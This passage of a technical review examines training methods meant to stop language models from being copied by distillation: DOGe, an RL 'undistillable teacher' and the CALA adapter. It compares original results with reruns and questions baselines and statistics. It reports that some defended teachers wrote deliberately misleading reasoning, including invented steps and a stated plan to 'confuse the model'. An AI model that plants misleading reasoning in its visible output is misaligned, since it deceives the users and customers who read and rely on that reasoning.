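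The KL divergence can also grow because the text has become more accurate. Suppose the proxy can't work out 17 × 6 and gives "102" and "112" a probability of 0.5 each. A teacher that gives the correct answer, 102, a probability of 0.95 and 112 a probability of 0.05 has a divergence of 0.49 from the proxy. A teacher with those probabilities reversed has the same divergence, so the KL term is the same for an excellent source of training data and a terrible one. A copier chooses a strong teacher because it differs from small models by being more accurate. Increasing the divergence at positions where the teacher is right and the proxy is unsure may therefore make the text better training data.

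DOGe may still work. The supervised loss penalizes the teacher for moving away from what it used to write, and the KL term rewards it for moving away from what the proxy would write. The teacher can keep its loss low with text that neither model would normally produce, such as stray words, needless doubt and pointless checks. Such text may well be poor training data, but it is just as bad for a customer who reads the trace.

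The harm may also fade during training, which the divergence can't predict. Because the proxy never trains on the defended text, it shows only how unusual the text is to a student before its first update. A copier's student trains for thousands of updates, and may get used to an odd style while still learning the reasoning. How much this happens probably depends on the student and the task. *JudgeStealer* found that its version of the defense did little to stop students from copying grading skill. Hartman and colleagues make the related criticism that using a proxy requires an assumption about the student's design, when the defense's owner usually knows nothing about the student.

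A defender could instead estimate the harm to the student directly. Antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's probabilities during generation, scores each candidate token by how much a proxy student's loss would rise after an update on it. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) takes the direction of its changes from a proxy whose parameters have been moved to make it worse at imitating the teacher. Both methods use the proxy to find which changes harm the student, while DOGe only moves the teacher away from its proxy.

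### Does the protection survive in released weights?

Li and colleagues claim two advantages for building the defense into the model itself. One is that it works under any decoding method. This is partly true, since greedy decoding and every kind of sampling start from the altered probabilities. But under greedy decoding, "which" in the apple example has to rise from 0.3 past 0.45 and overtake "so" before the output changes at all.

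Li and colleagues also claim that the protection holds even if outsiders get the weights, so developers of open models could apply DOGe before releasing them. This is much harder to accept. They count it as an advantage that a provider can swap output layers without changing the rest of the model, but anyone who has the weights can do the same.

The defense is easiest to undo when the original model is already public. Both teachers in the experiments are public models, so a copier could download the original and put its output layer back into the defended version. This restores the original teacher exactly, because the frozen stack is identical in the two versions. The same trick can work on a model that was never public if its design uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them on the way out, as some models do. To change the scoring without changing the stack's input, the defender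 has to store separate matrices for reading and scoring, and the reading matrix is a copy of the original output layer.

If no copy of the old layer exists, the copier can train a new one. The defense changes only the last step, from hidden state to token, so the hidden states still carry what the earlier layers computed about the problem. Fitting a single linear layer to fixed hidden states has no poor local solutions in which training could get stuck. The copier would need ordinary text from another source, and the new layer would pick up some of that text's style instead of recovering the teacher's own. Li and colleagues needed only 100 steps to add the defense, so removing most of it might take about as little training, though their experiments don't test this.

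Researchers who work on safeguards against harmful use face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal note that someone with full access to a model's weights can fine-tune all of them to erase its safeguards, so they train the model against such tampering. DOGe has no comparable step, and a copier would have to repair only one known layer.

The copier can also skip the output layer and train a student to match the teacher's hidden states, an established form of distillation that Li and colleagues mention in their survey of the field. DOGe leaves the layers before the output layer frozen, so the hidden states for a given text are the same as before the defense. Its protection therefore depends on the provider keeping the weights private and returning only text.

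## How well does DOGe work, in its own tests and in others' hands?

Li and colleagues reported that DOGe left its teachers about as accurate as before and lowered their students' scores by up to 39 points. Three other teams have since run DOGe as a baseline for their own defenses, and none reproduced both results. One found that it left the teachers intact but barely harmed the students, and the other two found that it badly damaged the teachers' text.

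### The original experiments

The teachers were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and the students in the main results were Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1b-it, both with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained the defense on GSM8K alone and then tested every model on four benchmarks: GSM8K, the MATH competition problems, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, with five options per question). With the DeepSeek teacher, accuracy changed by this many points:

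| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B student | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Gemma-3-1b-it student | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

The Qwen3-8B teacher gained 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH. Its Llama student lost 8.4 to 17.8 points, depending on the benchmark, and its Gemma student lost 15.2 to 23.1.

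It is safer to read the teacher results as showing no large change than as an improvement. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so two runs of a model that scores around 90% can easily differ by a point by chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the teachers improved because adversarial training made their reasoning more robust, but this is doubtful. They report no teacher trained with λ, the weight on the adversarial loss, set to zero, so plain fine-tuning on GSM8K replies might have produced the same gain. When they varied λ, teacher accuracy fell as the weight rose, the opposite of what their explanation predicts.

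The biggest student loss was 39 points on CommonsenseQA, where Li and colleagues describe the Gemma student's score as about five times worse than before. Those figures imply a fall from roughly 49% to roughly 10%, which is strange because random guessing among the five options would get 20%. Bad reasoning alone doesn't usually push a model that far below chance. More likely, the student often gave no answer the scoring program could read, perhaps because it rambled or never finished. Such a student is useless as it stands, but it may have lost much less knowledge than the score suggests.

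DOGe works only in a narrow range of λ. At 10⁻⁵, the teacher was nearly unchanged and the protection was modest. Li and colleagues got the results above with the default of 3 × 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁴, both the teacher's and the student's performance fell to near zero.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a second proxy student helps. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-1B as the student, adding Qwen3-1.7B to the usual proxy, Qwen3-4B, changed the student's losses by less than a point on every benchmark. They conclude that one proxy is enough. But the second proxy was a smaller model from the same family, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a more varied set would protect against more kinds of student.

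The paper contradicts itself on the choice of training data. In the body, Li and colleagues write that training the defense on Tulu, the broad instruction dataset, harms students more than training on GSM8K does, and that GSM8K better preserves the teacher's math performance. In the appendix, they write that Tulu improves the teachers more and harms students slightly less. The ranges they report don't show which dataset harms students more. The Llama student lost 6.4 to 21.3 points with Tulu and 8.4 to 20.8 with GSM8K.

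### Two meanings of "original student"

Li and colleagues report every student loss as a difference from an "original student", which they define in two ways. In the text, it is the clean student, distilled from the undefended teacher. In the captions of the results figures, it is "the unmodified pre-trained student model", which has had no distillation.

If the text is right, DOGe caused the 20-point loss, because both students went through the same training on the same questions. It is still unknown whether the copier gained anything overall, because that depends on the untouched student's score.

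If the captions are right, the student did worse after distillation than before it, but the experiment has no student trained on undefended text for comparison. Some of the damage may then have nothing to do with DOGe, because fine-tuning a very small model on a larger model's long reasoning can hurt it even when the text is unaltered. Suppose undefended traces would have lowered a student's score from 50% to 35%, and defended traces lowered it to 30%. The measured loss would be 20 points, of which DOGe caused five.

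The theorem behind DOGe requires another comparison, with a student whose teacher was trained on the supervised loss alone, but Li and colleagues don't report that either. Until someone resolves the ambiguity, perhaps from the released code, the losses in the table can't be used to measure the defense's own effect.

### How natural did the reasoning look?

To check whether customers would accept the altered reasoning, Li and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro label samples of it "natural" or "unnatural". It labelled 22% of the GSM8K samples unnatural, 31% of those for MATH, 19% for ARC and 28% for CommonsenseQA. They take this as evidence that most of the output goes unnoticed.

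They report no verdicts on the undefended teachers, though, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The judge's instructions list wordiness, repeated self-correction and explaining every tiny step as signs of unnatural thought. Ordinary reasoning models do all of these things, so the undefended teachers might also have failed fairly often. If they didn't, between a fifth and a third of the replies had visibly odd reasoning, which would be a serious drawback for a paid service.

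The sample was also small, at 30 replies per dataset. If the true rate were near 22%, a sample of that size could easily give anything from about 10% to 40%. None of the four percentages is possible with 30 yes-or-no verdicts, since six out of 30 is 20% and seven is 23%. Perhaps Li and colleagues averaged several rounds of judging, or the stated sample size is wrong.

### A rerun with intact teachers and small losses

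Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, ran DOGe on the same DeepSeek teacher and on four students, including the two from the original experiments. (They are a different team from the inventors of DOGe.) They averaged their results over five runs and compared each student with a clean student. For the two shared students, the scores in percent and the changes in points were:

| Student | Test | Clean student | DOGe student | Change | Change in the original paper |
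|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 35.1 | 32.3 | −2.7 | −12.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH | 8.3 | 7.0 | −1.3 | −20.8 |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | GSM8K | 46.2 | 43.8 | −2.4 | −22.7 |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | +0.3 | −20.4 |

The other two students, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not lose much more. Across all four, the GSM8K losses ranged from 1.4 to 4.4 points, so the students kept 92 to 98% of the clean student's score. The largest loss on any test was 5.8 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Scores fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of student and test, so the effect is probably real, but it is small, averaging 2.4 points over all 12.

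The results support the other half of the original claim, that the defense preserves the teacher's own performance. The defended teacher scored 91.8% on GSM8K, compared with 90.7% before, and its scores on MATH and MMLU-Pro changed by less than a point. A judge model also rated its writing about as natural as the original teacher's.

The MATH scores also give reason to doubt that the original baseline was a clean student. To lose 20.8 points, the Llama student must have started at 20.8% or higher. The clean Llama student scored 8.3% in this rerun, and *Trace Rewriting* reports 8.2% for the same student and teacher, so neither could have lost that much. This gap isn't proof, because the later teams also used different training settings and cut replies off at 2,048 tokens.

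### Reruns with damaged text

*Trace Rewriting* used the same DeepSeek teacher, with the published λ and temperature, and reported very different behavior. On MATH problems, the model's reasoning fell into long runs of repeated phrases very early. Over 150 samples, the text's perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for another language model to predict, dropped from 2.33 for the original teacher to 1.42 with DOGe. The repetition lowered perplexity because repeated phrases are easy to predict, though low perplexity usually goes with fluent writing.

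A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the same samples from 1 to 5. Naturalness fell from 4.12 to 2.03, readability from 3.96 to 2.26 and coherence from 3.97 to 2.91. The defended teacher also lost accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, though Li, Pan and colleagues had found almost no change on MMLU-Pro.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested DOGe on another family of models, with Gemma-3-12b-it as the teacher and Gemma-3-1b-it as the proxy. They tried several values of λ, and none protected the model strongly without substantially harming its output. They settled on 10⁻⁴, the highest weight that didn't make the teacher's text collapse. Li and colleagues' models had already failed at that weight, so a provider can't simply reuse a good λ from one model on another.

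Customers would see the damage in DOGe's replies. On one problem about a flower garden, the teacher defined its variables correctly and began to work out the number of purple flowers, then switched to Chinese for the word "more" and repeated a single Chinese character without end. Of DOGe's replies, 4.46% contained repetition loops, 0.74% contained strange or foreign-language tokens, and 4.91% had no final answer.

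The defended teacher also wrote much longer replies, averaging 1,465 tokens on 20 random GSM8K problems, compared with 247 for the original. The time per token did not change, but generating all 20 replies took 1,107 seconds instead of 200. A customer who pays by the token would have paid about six times as much.

Twenty problems are too few to estimate the average reply length reliably. The standard deviation was 818 tokens, about what would result if roughly two-thirds of the replies had reached a limit of 2,048 tokens and the rest were of normal length. In the broader count, a much smaller share of replies looped. Timings on a larger set also suggest a smaller increase. The teacher with DOGe took about twice as long to answer 7,473 problems as the same model with Ngo and Chattopadhyay's own defense, which steers the writing style. On the 20 problems, it took nearly five times as long.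 DOGe clearly lengthens this teacher's replies, but the typical factor may be closer to two or three than to six.

Despite this damage, a student trained on the unfiltered replies reached 91% accuracy. Ngo and Chattopadhyay attribute this to the early part of each reply, which was usually intact, so the student could learn the solution before the text became incoherent. They measured accuracy with answer forcing, which makes a model state a final answer in a fixed form. This technique also hides much of the harm to the teacher, because a reply that solves the problem in its first 200 tokens and then continues incoherently for another thousand still counts as correct.

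For their main comparison, Ngo and Chattopadhyay dropped replies with endless loops or missing answers before training the students. DOGe then did about as much harm as their style steering, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K by roughly 6 to 7% for Qwen3-8B and by 9 to 11% for Phi-4-mini. This is hard to reconcile with the 91%. Removing broken replies should help a student, and they describe the filter as favoring the copier. They may have scored the students differently, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

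Ngo and Chattopadhyay also used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a judge. On 50 GSM8K replies, it gave DOGe 4.48 for coherence and their own method 3.72. In *Trace Rewriting*, the same judge gave DOGe 2.91. Ngo and Chattopadhyay warn that the judge may give more weight to a fluent opening than to a broken ending. That would explain the disagreement, because DOGe's repetition began early in *Trace Rewriting*'s tests and late in theirs. This possible bias also makes a good score from a judge model weak evidence that customers would be satisfied.

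The "savings account vertical straight line" trace from Hartman and colleagues shows that such damage occurs, but not how often. They say DOGe's reasoning tends to change topic abruptly and repeat itself in different words. They did not measure DOGe's effect on students because they consider the method impractical. They think retraining the last layer on a narrow set of problems would make a model forget other skills, but the two results on MMLU-Pro conflict on this.

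### Why the results disagree

The reruns most likely differ because they applied the defense at different strengths. The printed formulas don't make clear how the adversarial loss is scaled, so the same λ may not give the same defense. Li, Pan and colleagues don't report the λ they used, but their results look like those of a weak setting, with an accurate teacher, natural text and students that learned almost everything. The repetition in *Trace Rewriting* looks like the result of a strong setting. If so, the reruns reflect the same tradeoff between protection and harm to the teacher, and the original paper's combination of high protection and little harm doesn't fit that tradeoff.

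The scoring method probably matters too. Li, Pan and colleagues and *Trace Rewriting* both used a strict kind of answer forcing, in which the tester adds the start of a "Final Answer" line to the student's reply and reads what the student writes next. Li and colleagues mention no such step. If many of their students failed because they never reached a readable answer, as the CommonsenseQA score suggests, answer forcing would have recovered a good part of the lost score. Both methods are legitimate, but scoring without forcing measures how the student behaves as delivered, while scoring with it comes closer to measuring what the student learned.

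The later teams also had little reason to tune DOGe for its best results, since each was promoting a rival defense. A more careful search for λ might produce better results than any of the reruns. But a provider would have to do the same search without knowing which student model to test against.

The best-supported estimate so far is that DOGe lowers a student's score by a few points relative to a clean student, and perhaps by up to ten at a stronger setting. The original losses of 20 to 39 points have not been replicated, and their baseline is uncertain. None of the reruns reports the student's score without distillation, so they don't show how much of the gain from distillation DOGe removes. The claim that teachers stay accurate has held up better, at least on mathematics, but accuracy is a poor measure of what customers lose, because a teacher can keep its score while its replies grow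 several times longer and some never end.

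## What other training methods build the resistance into the model?

DOGe's training never tests whether altered reasoning still leads to right answers, and it favors out-of-place words. Two methods from 2026 address these weaknesses. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues) uses reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for reaching right answers through its altered reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues) trains a small add-on called CALA, without changing the teacher's own weights, and concentrates on tokens that were already likely.

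### A reward for being right and unfamiliar

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring replies more probable. Zhan and colleagues look for the teacher with the highest average value of

R − β · KL(T* ‖ T) + η · KL(T* ‖ C)

R is the task reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. T* is the teacher in training, T is the original teacher, and C is a small proxy student. The β term penalizes T* for drifting from T. With η = 1, the last term rewards the teacher for writing what the proxy would not, which is meant to make the teacher undistillable. Changing the sign to η = −1 rewards the teacher for writing as the proxy would, which is meant to make it easier to distill.

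DOGe maximizes the same divergence from a proxy, but on replies that the original teacher wrote. This method instead scores the teacher on replies it writes during training, so the teacher loses the task reward if strange reasoning leads it to a wrong answer.

In practice, each reply s gets a divergence score of

ln T*(s) − ln C(s)

which is large when the teacher finds its own reply much more probable than the proxy does. Averaged over the teacher's replies, this score equals the KL divergence. Each model computes the probability of the whole reply with its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the two models don't need the same vocabulary. Suppose the teacher splits "strawberries" into two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9, and the proxy splits it into three with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The word's probability is 0.18 for the teacher and 0.12 for the proxy,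 and it adds ln(0.18/0.12) ≈ 0.41 to the score. DOGe can't do this, but Zhan and colleagues' main experiments didn't need it, since each proxy came from its teacher's own family.

The task reward and the divergence score have very different sizes, so the program puts both on a common scale. Within each group of replies to the same prompt, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, then adds the two results. Here is an invented group of four replies with η = 1:

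| Reply | Task reward | Divergence score | Task part | Divergence part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain solution, right answer | 1 | 10 | 0.50 | −1.10 | −0.60 |
| Wordy solution, right answer | 1 | 20 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| Odd detours, right answer | 1 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Odd detours, wrong answer | 0 | 50 | −1.50 | 1.10 | −0.40 |

The odd but correct reply gets the highest total, as intended, but the plain correct solution gets the lowest, below the wrong answer. If all four replies had been correct, the task part would have been zero for each, and only the divergence would have separated them. On easy problems, training therefore pushes the model almost entirely toward oddity, and only the β term limits this. The score is also summed over tokens, and each token raises it on average, so long replies tend to score higher than short ones.

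### The traps behind the name

Zhan and colleagues came to this method from a study of why ordinary distillation sometimes fails. They compared small Gemma and Qwen students with larger teachers of the same families and identified five "distillation traps":

- Very common tokens such as "the" dominate the KL divergence, mostly at positions where neither model is likely to write them. The student then works at matching tiny, meaningless probabilities.
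- In mathematics the two models agree at most positions and differ at the few where the argument can branch, so the useful signal is sparse. The average divergence per token was 0.1 to 0.2 in mathematics and 0.6 to 1.1 in open-ended writing.
- A loss computed from the probability of the whole reply ignores the teacher's probabilities for tokens that don't appear in it.
- Estimating how far the student is from the teacher by using replies the teacher wrote is numerically unstable. Some estimates came out negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence, and others were near 100 billion.
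- Teachers often prefer wrong solutions. When a student had written both a right and a wrong solution to a problem, the wrong one fitted the teacher's probabilities better on 23% of moderately hard mathematics problems for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen3-32B on a graduate-level knowledge test, the figure was 66%.

A teacher trained with η = 1 should make these traps worse, and the preference for wrong solutions did generally grow. On the same mathematics problems, it rose from 23% to 39% for Gemma-3-12B and from 36% to 46% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen's student collapsed even though the divergence per token for Qwen barely changed on those problems, from 0.208 to 0.207. Of the two measures, only the preference for wrong solutions can therefore help explain the collapse.

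All five traps concern a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities. The first four come from computing a divergence, and the fifth comes from having the teacher judge what the student wrote. Someone who copies a model by saving its replies and training on their tokens does neither.

### Students that collapsed, and what they trained on

The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, with Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B as proxies. The students were Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives percent accuracy on BigMath (math problems graded by difficulty, here level 4), CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro. The clean student learned from the original teacher by the same method as the last student.

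| Family and test | Original teacher | Undistillable teacher | Untouched student | Clean student | Student of undistillable teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BigMath | 63.9 | 64.9 | 41.3 | 49.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemma, CommonsenseQA | 78.6 | 79.1 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 27.6 |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro | 52.8 | 60.8 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| Qwen, BigMath | 62.5 | 65.1 | 52.6 | 50.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 83.7 | 83.9 | 74.4 | 74.0 | 26.3 |
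| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 65.5 | 68.3 | 29.7 | 45.7 | 12.3 |

These losses are far larger than any reproduced for DOGe, and the teachers mostly improved, as expected from a method that also rewards right answers. Two further pairs gave similar results on GSM8K. A Llama-3.1-8B teacher went from 81.7% to 81.2%, and its Llama-3.2-3B student fell from 67.2% before distillation to 6.4% after. Zhan and colleagues also trained teachers on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects. Gemma's accuracy held up, but Qwen3-8B fell from 65.5% to 48.2% on MMLU-Pro, so the training can damage skills it doesn't cover.

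The students often failed by reaching a correct intermediate answer, writing something like "Wait, let me verify", and then changing it to a wrong one. When Zhan and colleagues gave the teacher the students' unfinished replies, it kept the correct answer 89 to 95% of the time. Other students repeated a phrase until they reached the length limit, or confidently stated falsehoods.

However, none of these students learned from the teacher's text. Zhan and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a reply itself and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position. The student then minimizes KL(S ‖ T*), its own divergence from the teacher. Suppose the student has just written "So she earns 18 dollars." It gives the end of the reply a probability of 0.9 and "Wait" 0.1, while the undistillable teacher gives each 0.5. The divergence is

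0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

and training raises the student's probability of writing "Wait". To do this, a copier needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher never wrote. Commercial APIs don't usually return these. The people who can run this kind of distillation are mainly those who hold the teacher's weights.

The collapse is therefore little evidence about copying through an API. A student trained only on text might still pick up the habit of endless checking, since the teacher writes that way. But most of the checks in its training text would end in the right answer, and whoever trains the student could drop the replies that end in a wrong one. With ordinary teachers, the Gemma student learns about as well from text as from probabilities, scoring 48.5% on BigMath after plain fine-tuning and 49.5% after on-policy distillation. Fine-tuning a student on the undistillable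 teacher's text, the missing experiment, would also have taken relatively little compute. For the Qwen models, Zhan and colleagues report that training the undistillable teacher took 141.5 hours on an H100 processor, while sampling a teacher's replies takes about 50 and fine-tuning a student on them takes 9.8.

Some evidence suggests that changes of this kind can pass through text, but it comes from training teachers to be easier to learn from. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward teachers for staying close to the student, answering correctly and leaving out padding. Averaged over four reasoning tests, a small Qwen student trained on text alone scored 37.4% with the original teacher and 41.1% with the adapted one. A student trained on probabilities went from 39.2% to 45.5%, so the gain from text alone was about three-fifths as large. Harm may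 not pass through text as easily, because a teacher can openly write more clearly to help students but has to stay readable for its customers while hindering them.

The published examples suggest that the undistillable teachers no longer wrote very readable text. In one school problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The Qwen teacher quickly found her daily earnings, $18, and then discussed at length which wrong steps and foreign words it could add to "confuse the model". The Gemma teacher mentioned the Swahili word for eggs and the chemical symbol for gold. The Llama teacher switched in and out of French, invented a 10% income tax, and answered $16.20.

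A reward for divergence could easily produce odd writing, but it's hard to see how it would lead a model to discuss plans for misleading another model. More likely, a prompt asked for misleading steps, though the published prompts contain no such request. If there was such a prompt, some of the reported effect may come from it rather than from the reward. Either way, a copier who reads a few of these replies will know something is wrong.

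### CALA: an adapter beside the output layer

Dao and colleagues have a name for a right answer at the end of incoherent reasoning: "anti-distillation hacking". They noticed it in antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's probabilities during generation, and they designed CALA to avoid it. CALA freezes the whole teacher, including the output layer W, and adds a correction to the logits:

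z = W h + A(h)

A is the adapter, a small network that takes the hidden state h and returns one number for every token in the vocabulary. Dao and colleagues trained it on 6,800 mathematics questions with the original teacher's replies. As in DOGe, training uses saved text and doesn't include a check that the altered teacher still gets the right answer.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute how a proxy student's parameters would have to change to imitate the replies better, then move them a short distance in the opposite direction. This gives a temporary proxy that is slightly worse at imitating the teacher.
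2. Pull the adapted teacher's probabilities toward those of the worsened proxy. The pull is stronger at positions where the proxy is unsure what comes next.
3. Hold the adapted teacher near two anchors. One is the original teacher's prediction. The other comes from passing a hidden state from the middle of the stack through the output layer, which tends to give a fluent but less specialized prediction.
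4. Combine the two pressures, update the adapter, and discard the worsened proxy.

All the comparisons use short lists of likely tokens. For the pull in the second step, the program takes the worsened proxy's 50 most probable tokens and rescales both models' probabilities to add up to 1 over that list before computing the divergence. This removes DOGe's incentive to insert a stray foreign word, because making a word outside the list more likely doesn't reduce the loss, but it doesn't prevent such words. The anchors also use lists of 50, and if half of the teacher's probability moved to tokens outside all the lists, the rescaling would keep that shift from affecting any term in the loss. This may be why some of CALA's replies at high strength begin with an unexplained "absurd" and one contains about a thousand blank lines where its reasoning should be.

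### The weighting rule and the dial

The pull toward the worsened proxy and the pull toward the anchors can conflict, and a fixed weight between them would let one drown out the other. Dao and colleagues adjust the weight at every step. Let g_a be the gradient of the anti-distillation loss and g_u the gradient of the anchor losses. The alignment

a = (g_u · g_a) / ‖g_a‖²

measures how much of the anti-distillation update the anchor update already contains. The combined gradient is g_u + λ g_a, with

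λ = max(0, κ − a)

where κ is a margin that the designer chooses. With a margin of 1:

- If the alignment is −0.5, the anchors are undoing part of the protection, and the weight rises to 1.5.
- If it is 0.8, the anchors already supply most of the protection, and the weight is 0.2.
- If it is 1.3, they supply more than enough, and the weight is 0.

In the first two cases the alignment and the weight add up to 1, so the combined update always contains at least the required amount of the anti-distillation gradient. Dao and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction to the anchor update that meets the margin. They used a margin of 0.5, which would give weights of 1, 0 and 0 in the three cases. For small enough steps, the rule guarantees progress on a loss defined by the proxy, but it doesn't guarantee any effect on a real student.

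After training, a provider can set the strength of the defense by multiplying the adapter's correction by a number δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0 the output is exactly the original teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "so", "which" and "and" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the adapter adds 1.4 to the logit of "which". At δ = 0.25, "which" rises to 0.38 and "so" still leads with 0.53. At δ = 0.8, "which" has 0.57 and "so" has 0.37. The top token changes near δ = 0.5, and if the changed token is a digit, the answer may change too. The adjustable δ makes CALA easier to tune than DOGe, which must be retrained for each strength. But the defense is useless in released weights, since anyone who has them can set δ to 0.

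### What CALA protects, and at what price

Dao and colleagues defended DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the proxy, and trained Llama-3.2-3B students on the resulting text alone. They compared CALA with antidistillation sampling and, as a control, with an undefended teacher at various sampling temperatures. These are averages over three runs on GSM8K, with accuracy in percent and fluency as scored by GPT-4o mini on a scale of 1 to 100:

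| Setting | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Teacher fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, temperature 0.90 | 89.4 | 57.5 | 97.3 |
| No defense, temperature 1.26 | 88.3 | 57.7 | 96.4 |
| No defense, temperature 1.50 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 37.4 |
| CALA, δ = 0.25 | 89.4 | 56.1 | 97.5 |
| CALA, δ = 0.75 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 94.1 |
| CALA, δ = 0.80 | 79.9 | 47.7 | 87.5 |
| CALA, δ = 0.85 | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79.3 |
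| Antidistillation sampling, mildest | 89.2 | 60.5 | 96.4 |
| Antidistillation sampling, mild | 84.5 | 56.3 | 88.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strong | 79.1 | 50.8 | 64.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest | 66.3 | 40.4 | 36.6 |

The student scored 43.5% before distillation, and distillation from the undefended teacher at temperature 0.90 added 14 points. At δ = 0.25, CALA removed 1.5 of those points, which is less than the variation between runs. At δ = 0.75, it removed 38% of the gain, and the teacher lost 6.4 points. At δ = 0.80, it removed 70%, but the teacher got one problem in five wrong instead of one in ten. Few paying customers would accept that, and the student still gained 4 points. Distillation made the student worse only at the highest strength, where nearly a third of the teacher's answers were wrong.

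The temperature control supports the method. At temperature 1.5, the teacher's accuracy dropped by almost 30 points, but its student's dropped by only 1.4. Plain noise therefore harms the teacher's customers far more than it hinders copiers. CALA's text reduced its students' accuracy by much more than 1.4 points, with a far smaller loss for the teacher, so the adapter must be doing something more specific than lowering quality.

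CALA led antidistillation sampling by 3 to 4.5 points at the three milder settings. The lead at the mildest setting is misleading because antidistillation sampling produced better students there than no defense did. At the strongest setting, CALA's student scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 5.5 points) that Dao and colleagues don't rely on them.

Protection was weaker on other tests, which used one run per setting. On MMLU, the student scored 25.6% before distillation and 51.2% after distillation from the undefended teacher. With CALA at the highest strength tested, the student still reached 47.0%, although the teacher's accuracy fell from about 70% to 63.5%. On MATH, distillation raised the student's score only from 9.7% to about 14%, so there was little gain for the defense to prevent.

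Dao and colleagues also ran and tuned DOGe's released code, effectively a fourth independent rerun. In some versions, the teacher's accuracy collapsed to 31%. In the usable ones, teachers scored 83 to 87% and students 55 to 57%. DOGe removed at most 2.5 points of the same 14-point gain, while CALA removed 5.3 points with a teacher at 83%.

### Which parts of CALA matter?

Dao and colleagues removed CALA's components in turn. Without the anchor to the original teacher, accuracy at δ = 0.80 fell to 50.9%. Without the middle-layer anchor and the restriction to likely tokens, the teacher scored 76.0% and the student still scored 52.7%, so customers lost more accuracy than with full CALA and the copier lost less. Both effects are large enough to be convincing.

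The evidence for worsening the proxy is weaker. With teachers at 65 to 67% accuracy, the student scored 34.2% under the full method and 41.0% with an unchanged proxy. But the 34.2% came from a single run at the noisiest setting, where three runs averaged 39.2%. At the milder settings, the student's score with an unchanged proxy was within about two points of its score under the full method.

This is unsurprising because the step is so small. Dao and colleagues moved the proxy's parameters, more than a billion of them, by a total distance of 0.001. To a first approximation, the loss then rises by 0.001 times the length of the gradient, so a gradient of length 5 would raise it by 0.005. The worsened proxy is almost the same model as the original proxy. Much of CALA's effect may therefore come from making a strong teacher write more like a weak model, whose text is less useful to a student of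 similar ability.

### Costs, other students and an audit by hand

An H100 processor took 25.8 seconds to answer a batch of 64 prompts with the undefended teacher, 31.5 seconds with CALA and 89.2 seconds with antidistillation sampling, which runs a proxy for every token. CALA's peak memory use was 20.2 gigabytes, almost the same as the undefended teacher's, while antidistillation sampling used 39.3. CALA's 22% slowdown is modest, but it adds to a large provider's costs on every reply. DOGe adds no computation per token.

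CALA's text also hurt a student from another family. Gemma-2-2B-IT scored 3.6 to 8.2 points lower with CALA than with antidistillation sampling at similar teacher accuracy. With Qwen2.5-3B, the two methods were about even at mild settings, and CALA was clearly worse at strong ones. At the strongest setting, this student scored 67.7% after learning from a teacher that scored 65.1%. This is surprising because Qwen2.5-3B, unlike Gemma, belongs to the same family as the proxy. Perhaps it was already good enough at school mathematics that CALA's text did little harm, but Dao and colleagues don't report its score before distillation.

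They inspected traces by hand to see whether the visible reasoning was still sound. They took one trace from each method for each of 50 GSM8K problems, at a teacher accuracy of about 79%, then shuffled the traces and hid which method had produced them. A trace counted as valid if its steps were correct, its answer followed from them, and it was complete enough to check. By this standard, 36 of 50 CALA traces and 31 of 50 traces from antidistillation sampling were valid. Only the CALA trace was valid on 11 problems, and only the antidistillation sampling trace on 6. A fair coin tossed 17 times would split at least this unevenly a third of the time, so the audit doesn't show that CALA produces sounder reasoning.

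The audit gives a rough idea of what customers would see. CALA answered 42 of the 50 problems correctly, but in 6 of those 42 the reasoning was wrong, inconsistent or incomplete. Without an audit of the undefended teacher, no one can tell how many of the 6 the adapter caused. The fluency scores don't help answer this, because the judge was told to ignore mathematical correctness.

### How the three methods compare

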